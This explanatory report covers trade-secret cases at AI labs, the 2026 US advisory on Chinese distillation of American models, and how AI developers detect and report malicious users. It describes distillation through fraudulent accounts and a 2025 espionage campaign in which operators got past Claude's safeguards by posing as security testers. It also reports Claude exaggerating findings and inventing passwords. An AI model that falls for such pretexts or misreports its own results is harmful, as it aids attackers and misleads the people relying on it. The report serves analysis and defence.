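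Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Sanctions don't require a jury verdict, so the government could act against Ding's business network after failing to prove in court that he meant to help the Chinese state.

Other economic-espionage cases have failed too. A judge cleared the Chinese chip maker Fujian Jinhua of stealing data from the American company Micron (South China Morning Post, *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*). In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case against China's Pangang Group. The law firm Sidley observed in *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* that criminal courts are often the hardest place to get a result. Prosecutors had an easier task with Xu Yanjun, the aviation spy, because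 he was an intelligence officer.

Britain and Australia define the crime differently. Britain's National Security Act 2023, which McCallum had supported in his London speech, punishes taking trade secrets without authorisation with up to 14 years in prison if the thief acts for a foreign power or intends to benefit one. Australia's equivalent requires that the thief work for or with a foreign government, or be directed, funded or supervised by one. Ding's prosecutors would have had even less chance in Australia, because they never showed that any government was involved in the theft.

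### The recorder at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port. Executives used the room to discuss unreleased research, product plans and dealings with governments.

Investigators believe that Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, planted the device on 28 September. Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* describes the evidence in the criminal complaint. Security cameras recorded him many times near the conference room, which he was not authorised to use. He had asked a workplace software tool about meeting rooms, calendars and where the leadership sat. A chatbot account linked to his wife contained questions about how to build a continuous recorder,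 encrypt its memory card and listen remotely. Some of the questions matched technical details of the device.

OpenAI must have supplied the recorder, the camera footage and the record of his workplace questions. The source of the chatbot questions is less clear. If they came from ChatGPT, OpenAI was the victim but also held conversations from a suspect's household, and it would matter a great deal whether it searched them itself or waited for a warrant.

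The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. According to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which cites *Fortune*, searches of his home and phone found similar electronic parts, along with photographs of another recorder and of television panels elsewhere at OpenAI. The company said it had no sign of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data.

Officials have hinted, but not said, that Saudi Arabia was behind the device. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, used the arrest to call the protection of American "SI", or super intelligence, one of the bureau's highest counter-intelligence priorities. Prosecutors told the court that an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI project, and that Alfozan had looked up OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry and the state AI company Humain. Freedom Bunker's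 *'Once He Leaves, The Case Is Over'* (2026) points out that they did not allege that the royal told him to plant the device or steal anything. In the same filing they left open whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government "or both", according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. A job offer from home and a consulate's help for an arrested citizen are innocent enough in themselves, but neither would explain a hidden recorder, if prosecutors can prove that it was his.

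Judge Alex Tse first kept Alfozan in jail. Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, the Saudi consulate had offered to pay whatever bail the court set, and the United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors also cited a former Twitter employee who left the country before they could charge him with helping Saudi officials. On 24 November, Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a foreign agent, and prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026).

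Alfozan faces a single charge of intercepting oral communications. To convict him, prosecutors would not need to decrypt the recordings, show that they contained trade secrets or identify who was going to hear them. That makes it a sensible charge to start with after the Ding ruling.

### The steps of a referral

A case against an employee normally goes through six steps.

1. Detection. The company notices a strange transfer or object, or someone tips it off. Alert staff may do better than software, as OpenAI's discovery shows.
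2. Preserving evidence. The company copies logs and camera footage before its systems overwrite them, and notes who handled each item, so that the defence can't plausibly suggest tampering. It should be slow to confront the suspect. Google's interview alerted Ding, and the statement he signed committed him to destroying copies that the FBI might later have needed.
3. Contact with the FBI. The company or its lawyers call the local field office. American companies generally have no duty to report the theft of their own secrets. Once agents start directing the company's searches, a court may treat it as an arm of the government and apply the constitutional limits on searches.
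4. Search. Agents show a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime, usually with the company's logs, and get a warrant.
5. Charge. Prosecutors can start quickly with a complaint, which is a sworn statement to a judge, as they did with Alfozan. To try a serious federal crime they normally need an indictment from a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears only the prosecution's side.
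6. Trial. The company's engineers and investigators explain in public what the suspect took and how they know. Ding's trial began 22 months after his arrest.

A planned flight determined how quickly both companies acted, and it is why the FBI moved within days. A private lawsuit would have been much too slow to stop Ding from leaving.

### Why companies hesitate to call

A referral can embarrass a company. The Ding indictment described how an engineer had evaded Google's monitoring with a notes app and could appear to be at work by lending a colleague his badge. Customers and investors might reasonably wonder what else Google had missed.

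A trial can expose more secrets. Prosecutors have to prove that the stolen information was valuable and secret, so jurors need to see it. Jurors in Ding's trial had over 100 technical documents to work through, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). And because the law asks whether the owner took reasonable measures, the defence can demand evidence of how well the company guarded its files.

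A company that reports a theft to the authorities also loses control of the case, because it can't call off a prosecution the way it can settle a lawsuit. Google reported a thief, and the espionage convictions in the national-security case that followed were overturned, though the theft convictions stand. Google may recover less than $190,000, and "the material is still gone" (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*).

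In trade-secret prosecutions, American law requires judges to issue whatever protective orders are needed to keep the secrets confidential, within the ordinary rules of a fair trial. An order can limit who on the defence side sees a document, require expert witnesses to promise secrecy and keep exhibits out of the public file. Before a judge allows disclosure, the owner can explain under seal why the information should stay secret, and the government can appeal at once if the judge allows disclosure anyway. The owner keeps its legal protection when it gives the material to prosecutors. Prosecutors can also describe the secrets in general terms. The Ding indictment describes seven categories of documents without revealing anything an engineer could use.

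These special rules apply only to trade-secret crimes. In a case like Alfozan's, the judge can still restrict evidence under general criminal procedure, but OpenAI would have weaker guarantees. No order can stop the defendant's lawyers from seeing the evidence against their client or spare a company embarrassment. The orders do reduce the risk that reporting a theft will expose the secrets, which is probably what matters most to a frontier developer.

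### Vetting staff

A referral comes after the damage, so some companies would like the state to help them decide beforehand whom to trust. A company can confirm a degree or call a former employer, but only an intelligence agency might know that an applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer. Governments already help in other industries. American nuclear power plants send the FBI the fingerprints of staff who have unescorted access, and Australia lets operators of critical infrastructure request background checks on key workers, including an assessment by ASIO. Frontier developers could ask for similar checks on the few people who can access model weights.

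Vetting might not have caught either man. Google hired Ding three years before his first upload and the offer from Rongshu, so a check in 2019 would probably have found nothing. Repeated checks would have had a better chance, because by April 2023 Rongshu's head was telling investors that Ding was his chief technology officer. An agency might have known about Alfozan's royal contact, but knowing a prince is not illegal, and OpenAI was itself meeting Saudi officials.

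The law limits how a company can act on a suspicion. American civil-rights law forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin. Immigration law also stops most employers from preferring citizens over refugees and many permanent residents, unless a law or government contract requires it. Jobs that require a security clearance are an exception, but most jobs at AI companies do not require one. If an agency informally warned an employer about an applicant, the employer therefore could not safely act on the applicant's nationality, and the applicant could not answer an accusation that nobody had disclosed. Britain's Equality Act has a broader exception for national security, but any discrimination must still be proportionate.

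Even a good check would mostly flag innocent people, because thieves are rare. Suppose five of a company's 5,000 employees are thieves, and a check catches four of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 100 honest people. If the check counts foreign relatives, travel or contacts as warning signs, nearly all of those 100 will be immigrants.

That is a serious drawback for AI companies, because so many of their researchers come from abroad. Ding and Alfozan had lived in the United States for over a decade and were permanent residents, as are many of the colleagues a stricter rule would exclude. Suspicion of Chinese researchers had already damaged trust before Ding's arrest. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Chhabria said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country. He later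 rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. Harsh vetting could also help foreign recruiters. The royal reportedly told Alfozan that "Saudi needs you more," and an engineer whose employer treated him as a suspect might be more willing to agree.

Checks on behaviour avoid much of this. A company can limit who may copy sensitive files, require staff to declare outside jobs and investigate unusual transfers, and it can apply these rules to everyone. Google had most of these rules when Ding began copying files, but it did not look at the right logs for 19 months.

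## Copying models through their answers: the September 2026 advisory

Linwei Ding had to smuggle documents out of Google. A company that only wants a rival model's abilities can copy them more easily through distillation, using customer accounts. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI publicly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American frontier developers' models. Some of those developers, which compete with the accused companies, had been making similar accusations for months.

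### How a student model learns from its teacher

In distillation, the teacher is the model that supplies the answers and the student is the model that trains on them. The student's developer writes a list of prompts, sends them to the teacher and stores each prompt with its answer. For every pair, the student calculates p(answer | prompt), the probability that it would have produced that exact answer itself. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make this sum, taken over all the pairs, as small as possible:

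Σ −log p(answer | prompt)

The logarithm heavily penalises answers to which the student assigns a low probability. An answer with a probability of 1 per cent adds about 4.6 to the sum, one with 50 per cent adds about 0.7, and a certain answer adds nothing. As the sum falls, the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher would, often on similar new prompts too. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token of an answer adds its own term to the sum. The student can therefore learn far more from a long worked solution than from a bare result, which is one reason developers usually hide their models' full reasoning from users.

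A developer that owns both models can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to tokens it did not output, while an outsider usually gets only the text.

Distillation with the model owner's permission is ordinary practice, because large models are expensive to run and a smaller model trained on their answers can often do a particular job nearly as well. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, gives several examples. OpenAI offers business customers a distillation tool, the image company Black Forest Labs distilled its best model into smaller ones, and the Allen Institute for AI used the technique for its open model Olmo 3. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not let other companies train competing models on their models' answers.

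According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), how much a student model gains depends partly on how many answers its developer can collect and how much computing power the developer has. The forum lists mathematics, coding, image analysis and general reasoning among the usual targets. A rival can also use the teacher model to write training problems, clean up data or mark the student's own attempts. A student trained on those marks isn't imitating the teacher's answers, so it might eventually beat the teacher at some tasks.

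The student does not acquire the teacher's weights, design or training methods, and it doesn't reliably acquire the safeguards. Copying doesn't transfer filters that run outside the teacher, and the student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if somebody trains it to. The developers present these missing safeguards as the main danger to the public. The danger is real, especially when a company releases the student's weights and anyone can train the remaining refusals away, but it depends on what the student's developer does as well as on the copying.

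### From company reports to an official accusation

OpenAI suggested in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission. In a memo of 12 February 2026 to the House of Representatives' committee on China, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. According to The News, OpenAI had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees getting round its access restrictions, and it said that employees had written code to collect answers automatically. Also on 12 February, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at a model's reasoning, but it did not say who was responsible.

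The most detailed account followed on 23 February, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Each request looked harmless. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Resellers had helped to hide who was sending the requests.

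Anthropic said it had identified the three companies with high confidence by matching network addresses and technical details of the requests. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic's partners had seen some of the same actors on their own systems. This would be strong evidence in court, but Anthropic published only its conclusions and one approximate prompt, not the logs.

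Anthropic also passed indicators to other developers, cloud companies and "relevant authorities", apparently without being legally required to. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, issued a memo accusing mainly Chinese organisations of distilling American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the memo came shortly before Donald Trump's planned visit to Beijing. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Kratsios promised that the government would share information about such attempts with American AI companies.

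In a 10 June letter to two senators, seen by Reuters, Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later gave a figure of more than 151 million messages in three months, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

The government also adopted the companies' language. Anthropic had described "industrial-scale campaigns" in February, and Kratsios used the same phrase in April. In September the agencies put "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns" in the title of their advisory.

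### What rivals may tell each other

Each developer sees only part of a campaign, because distillers spread their requests across several developers, cloud companies and resellers. Amazon, for example, promises its cloud customers that it will not show their conversations to the companies whose models they use. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three rivals had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation.

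Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* reported that the companies were unsure how much American antitrust law let them share. The law punishes competitors that agree to limit competition. Exchanging suspicious network addresses is probably lawful, but agreeing to refuse the same customers can look like a boycott, and agreeing to delay new models can look like a plan to restrict supply. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, later testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". If so, the alliance that Bloomberg reported was very limited. xAI, whose Grok models the Chinese companies allegedly copied too, is also not a member.

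Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* compares this with an earlier worry about sharing information on hacking. In 2014 the antitrust authorities said that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats, and Congress added legal protection for this sharing the following year. That protection doesn't clearly cover distillation, because offenders misuse a commercial service without using malware or breaking in. A separate privacy statute restricts what providers can disclose about their customers.

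CNAS suggests that companies could share less by exchanging hashes, which are short codes calculated from suspicious prompts. A match would show that two companies had received the same prompt without either revealing it. Ordinary hashes change completely if a single word changes, and Anthropic saw many variations of one prompt, so the companies would need codes that also match near-copies.

On 23 July, a bipartisan group of two senators and two representatives introduced a bill to protect companies that work together on AI security risks, including distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. It would even protect agreements to delay a model, if the companies notified the Justice Department first. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce the risk. The Just Security article, written by people who helped to shape the bill, says abuse is highly unlikely.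 This is probably too confident about delays, because companies with a model already on sale could profit from holding back the next one. The article also concedes that rivalry, as well as the law, keeps the laboratories from cooperating.

### What the agencies alleged

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) is an unclassified document that anyone may share. The agencies called for sharing information with allied nations, but no other Five Eyes government co-authored the document, although all of them had co-authored the 2023 warning about Volt Typhoon.

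| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported, February to June | What the agencies alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Copied from 12 American models to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Copied reasoning and coding skills for its M2 model |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Improved its models' coding, customer-service dialogue and image creation |
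| StepFun | No figure | Copied from nine Claude and GPT models for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | No figure | Took billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026 |

The advisory deserves some weight because it has more detail than the earlier official accusations and three agencies with access to secret intelligence signed it. But it does not distinguish what the agencies' own intelligence revealed from what the developers told them. For total scale, it gives only "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". Anthropic's first report alone implied a larger total, since the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that its 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens.

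A developer's logs can show what a customer asked, but not what the customer did with the answers. The agencies would need evidence from inside Moonshot, or signs in the finished model, to know that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on GPT-4o data. They may well have such evidence, but the attribution section doesn't describe any. Some of the traffic may not have been distillation. The agencies reported that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software work. This would break Anthropic's rules, since Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but writing software with a model is different from training on its answers.

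The agencies' dates for DeepSeek are wrong. They say it copied from the 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but two of those models came out later: OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 existed. It later updated both R1 and V3 and might have copied from newer models to do so, but the agencies' dates would still be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it. These mistakes don't clear either company, but they suggest that nobody checked the lists carefully before three agencies published them.

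Two of the advisory's broadest claims have the least support. The agencies wrote that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' development rather than a supplement, which they inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A large number of requests shows that a company wanted the answers, but not how much the answers improved its model. The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of copied data. The figure is incomplete, but DeepSeek had warned that it excluded earlier research and experiments.

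The agencies said the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but gave no evidence alongside the claim. American intelligence analysts normally use "likely" for a probability of about 55 to 80 per cent. Chinese officials could have learned what the companies were doing from Anthropic's blog. Awareness also falls well short of direction or funding, so the advisory's wording does not establish that this was a state operation.

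### The recommended defences

The agencies recommended that developers watch for signs such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance, or a single subscription with as much activity as a large company. They also wanted developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* adds that the advisory maps the methods to a standard catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which should help security teams that already use the catalogue.

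The most contentious recommendation is to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the answers become less useful for training. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), which proposes a new defence, reports that the leading earlier methods made the original model significantly worse, as well as the copy. The agencies say Chinese companies also test answers for such alterations. An honest customer whose heavy use looked suspicious could be paying for deliberately worse answers. Closing the account would be fairer, because the customer would know and could complain.

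### How much copying explains

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to the research group Epoch AI. That is a small gap for companies with so little computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined. Meserole testified that distillation had helped to cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Britain's AISI found that the gap in hacking ability between closed models and those with downloadable weights narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Copying could explain a shrinking gap, but so could better Chinese research.

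The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated that distillation closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese models should be about 13 months behind American ones based on computing power alone, but are only six and a half months behind. The estimate is probably too high if it attributes that whole difference to distillation, because that leaves no role for engineering skill or published research.

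*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay on a researcher's blog, takes the opposite view. It concedes that answers from a leading model give a student model an excellent start in reasoning, but argues that they are not the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing access to them would not slow that progress much.

CNAS leans towards the agencies' position. It argues that companies in a highly competitive market would not keep paying for distillation if it did not work, and cites Chinese researchers who say the industry relies on it. It also compares the tokens in Anthropic's report with the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimated DeepSeek had used to teach R1 by example, and says that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". But a third of Lambert's range is eight to 21 times as large, and DeepSeek had far less than a third. Its 150,000 of the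 16 million exchanges would be roughly 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 set. The comparison works much better for MiniMax.

A direct test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied answers. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Some indirect evidence suggests that distilled models do more than imitate. Kratsios claimed in his April memo that they never match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. Distillation probably explains a substantial part of how Chinese companies keep up, but nobody has shown that it is the core.

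### Whether copying is theft

The agencies' summary accuses the six companies of "extraction" and of violating terms of use, but does not use the word "theft". CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* recast the allegation as theft of trade secrets. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, had already said in July that his agency viewed Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual-property theft.

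Breach of contract is the easiest charge to support. If a customer accepts terms that forbid training a competing model and trains one anyway, the developer can close the account or sue, though collecting damages from a company in China is harder.

Copyright law is poorly suited to stopping this kind of copying. American law protects only works with a human author, so a model's answers generally have no copyright, and OpenAI's terms give customers any rights the company has in them. Developers might have a better argument in Britain and New Zealand, which have long had provisions for computer-generated works.

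Trade-secret law is more promising but uncertain. A developer can hardly call an answer secret when it sells the same answer to anyone who asks, and American law expressly allows reverse engineering. Hidden reasoning is a stronger candidate, because a company that extracts it by trickery might be using improper means, as the law requires. The number of answers copied may matter too. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using software to copy a large part of a database of insurance quotes could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. No one has tested that reasoning on a language model's answers at this scale, and the secrets taken would be harder to identify than in Ding's case, where prosecutors could point to particular files.

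Lying to get access might be a crime regardless of who owns the answers. CNAS thinks fraudulent credentials could support charges of wire fraud or unauthorised computer access. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group of resellers that had stolen its customers' credentials, with defendants in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. However, stealing credentials is a much clearer wrong than using a paid account for a forbidden purpose.

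China's commerce ministry called distillation "a common practice", including in the United States, and accused Washington of double standards and of seeking an AI monopoly, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer AP's questions. The public therefore has a denial from the Chinese government, which the agencies accused only of knowing about the distillation, but little from the companies, which could say what they did.

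The charge of double standards is awkward for the developers, who trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* describes three lawsuits by music publishers against Anthropic. One covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion. Anthropic says its use of lyrics was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission.

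In June 2025, in a case that authors brought against Anthropic, a judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The same distinction fits distillation, where developers have a good complaint about fake accounts and broken promises but a much weaker one about another company's model learning from theirs.

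### Who gains from the accusation

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gain when intelligence agencies endorse a complaint about their competitors. Chinese companies sell capable models cheaply or give them away, and customers may hesitate to use these models if they hear they are stolen. Anthropic had especially much at stake because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In June, Fortune's *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026) asked how well the company could defend its lead over China with the US government's help.

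Anthropic had also argued from its findings that people were wrong to see rapid Chinese progress as evidence that export controls on chips had failed, because much of that progress came from American models. Its June letter asked Congress to close loopholes in the chip rules and punish the laboratories responsible for the copying. The argument is also convenient for an administration that restricts chip sales, since it explains away the most obvious evidence against the policy.

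Some Americans could lose out too. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that supporters of open models fear restrictions even on models made without distillation. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. University researchers depend on models they can download and examine. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes a problem for American start-ups, which are not allowed to train on Claude's answers but can legally learn from a Chinese open model that may have been trained on them.

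The developers have a commercial motive, but their complaint may still be true. Victims usually hold the evidence, and police rely on them too. But police normally check a victim's account, and here the public cannot tell how much checking the agencies did. The mistake over dates makes a check more necessary. CAISI could examine a sample of each developer's logs and publish how many of the attributions it confirmed, without releasing customers' conversations.

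### Sanctions, export measures and bills

The advisory imposed no penalty. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, responded by threatening sanctions and addition to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods or technology. His threat applied to covert campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation is not IP theft. China's commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet later that month.

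An Entity List designation could cut a company off from American goods but leave American developers legally free to serve it, because, according to CNAS, the Commerce Department does not currently treat answering questions over the internet as an export. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate such access. CNAS also wants the president to declare a national emergency, so that the government could prohibit American companies from serving the Chinese developers that distil their models. Its plan would impose full financial sanctions on the resellers from the start, and on the developers only if they did not stop distilling the models.

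The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the State Department publish a list of distillers and would authorise sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April, more than four months before the agencies issued their advisory. A public list would make a mistake more serious, because a company listed in error would have to rebut evidence held by its competitors and an intelligence agency.

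## Reporting malicious users to the authorities

A distiller's questions look harmless individually, but other users ask a model to help them break into a ministry or track a warship, or describe shootings to it for days. The developer may be the only outsider who knows, and it can close the account without anyone's permission. Reporting the user to the police or an intelligence agency is harder, because the evidence comes from private conversations and most flagged users are harmless.

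### From an automated flag to a public report

Most cases start with classifiers, models trained to recognise particular kinds of request, which scan conversations and flag suspicious ones. Human investigators also look for misuse. Using both methods, Anthropic found and banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Other cases start with a tip. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how OpenAI warned Anthropic about offenders who had returned to OpenAI's platform. The warning led Anthropic to a fake grassroots campaign in Kenya on its own platform.

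An investigator then reads the flagged conversations and looks for related accounts. A hacking request proves little by itself, since defenders make such requests too. The account holder may also be a victim. In one case, criminals spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with a stolen key, a code that lets software use Claude at the key owner's expense.

AI developers infer who is behind an account from clues such as language, targets and careless remarks. One user told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. The evidence is usually weaker, and Anthropic rates its confidence. It had high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind one influence operation, but low confidence that a user trying to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security.

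The developer also has to decide when to ban the account. An early ban limits the damage but warns the offender, while waiting produces more intelligence but gives the offender more time. An agency might prefer to wait, but the company would then be knowingly serving a dangerous customer. Even a prompt ban can't take back what the user already has. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The system runs on local computers with a different model, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the account.

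The company may then notify victims, other companies and the authorities. Any public report comes last, and developers choose which cases to publish.

### The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude to hack into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

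The operators had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it ran before Anthropic detected it. By then, the group had stolen data from some victims. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with authorities it did not name. The public learned of the campaign on 13 November, about two months after detection.

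Outsiders could verify almost none of this. Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, so security teams could not use the report to search their own networks for the same attackers. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the Chinese state was behind the group but did not publish the evidence or say whether an intelligence agency had helped it reach that judgement. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because victims may want privacy and a full explanation would help future attackers avoid detection. But Anthropic also used the report to argue that security teams should adopt AI, which it sells. The best reason to believe the account is that it includes embarrassing admissions that a simple lie got past Claude's safeguards and that Claude made things up.

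### Iranian tracking of US Navy ships

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a user linked to Iran had Claude help compile handbooks for targeting American naval forces. The material included names of US personnel from the captions of public military photographs, identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, and a list of websites that exposed naval movements. The user also had Claude collect known weaknesses in shipboard equipment. They used the same account to design software for Iranian state systems, including a platform for tracking people by their number plates and phones.

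All the naval information was public, and the danger came from compiling it. That also made the case useful to the Navy, which could remove names from captions or press a website to stop showing ship positions, even if Iran already had the handbooks. Anthropic banned the account and shared what it knew with "government authorities". It did not say which authorities, when it detected the user, or how long the work had gone on. The United States was at war with Iran for part of the period, so even a few weeks' delay could have mattered.

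A reader can confirm that such photographs and websites exist, but not that an Iranian used Claude to collect them. Other cases in the report are easier to check. Anthropic published indicators for a Russian espionage operation and noted that Microsoft had described the same attack on hotel wifi in July. Its findings about a commercial surveillance company also matched a 2023 investigation by the journalists' network Forbidden Stories, based on a leaked brochure.

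It is much less clear which foreign governments Anthropic told. A Chinese security bureau asked Claude for the meeting point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Another Chinese user built software for planning attacks on air defences and loaded it with 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate, but does not say whether Canada or Taiwan received a warning. An American agency could have passed the Vancouver case to CSIS through the Five Eyes, though there is no public evidence that one did.

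### Russian and Iranian influence operations

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two propaganda campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian one "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines".

The Russian operators ran a fake research institute, the Social Research Center, and hired people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) adds in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees wrote much of the institute's material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. These reports gave OpenAI an unusually good view of the campaign, though they contained a lot of boasting. In some conversations, the operators asked for help finding incidents they could take credit for.

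OpenAI therefore had to check the reports against events. The operators claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold activities about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet had reported one such event. Polish coverage of the event then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reported that OpenAI could not confirm some of the operators' other claims, such as that they had spread fake leaked recordings in Bolivia.

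The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, published over about 15 months from July 2025 to October 2026. These dates don't show when OpenAI could first have noticed the campaign.

OpenAI found signs connecting the Russian campaign to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania, a reported successor to the propaganda network of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, but did not formally blame it. OpenAI thought a commercial contractor might be behind the Iranian campaign but could not identify one. It gave information about both operations to "relevant authorities", according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*, but again did not publicly name those authorities.

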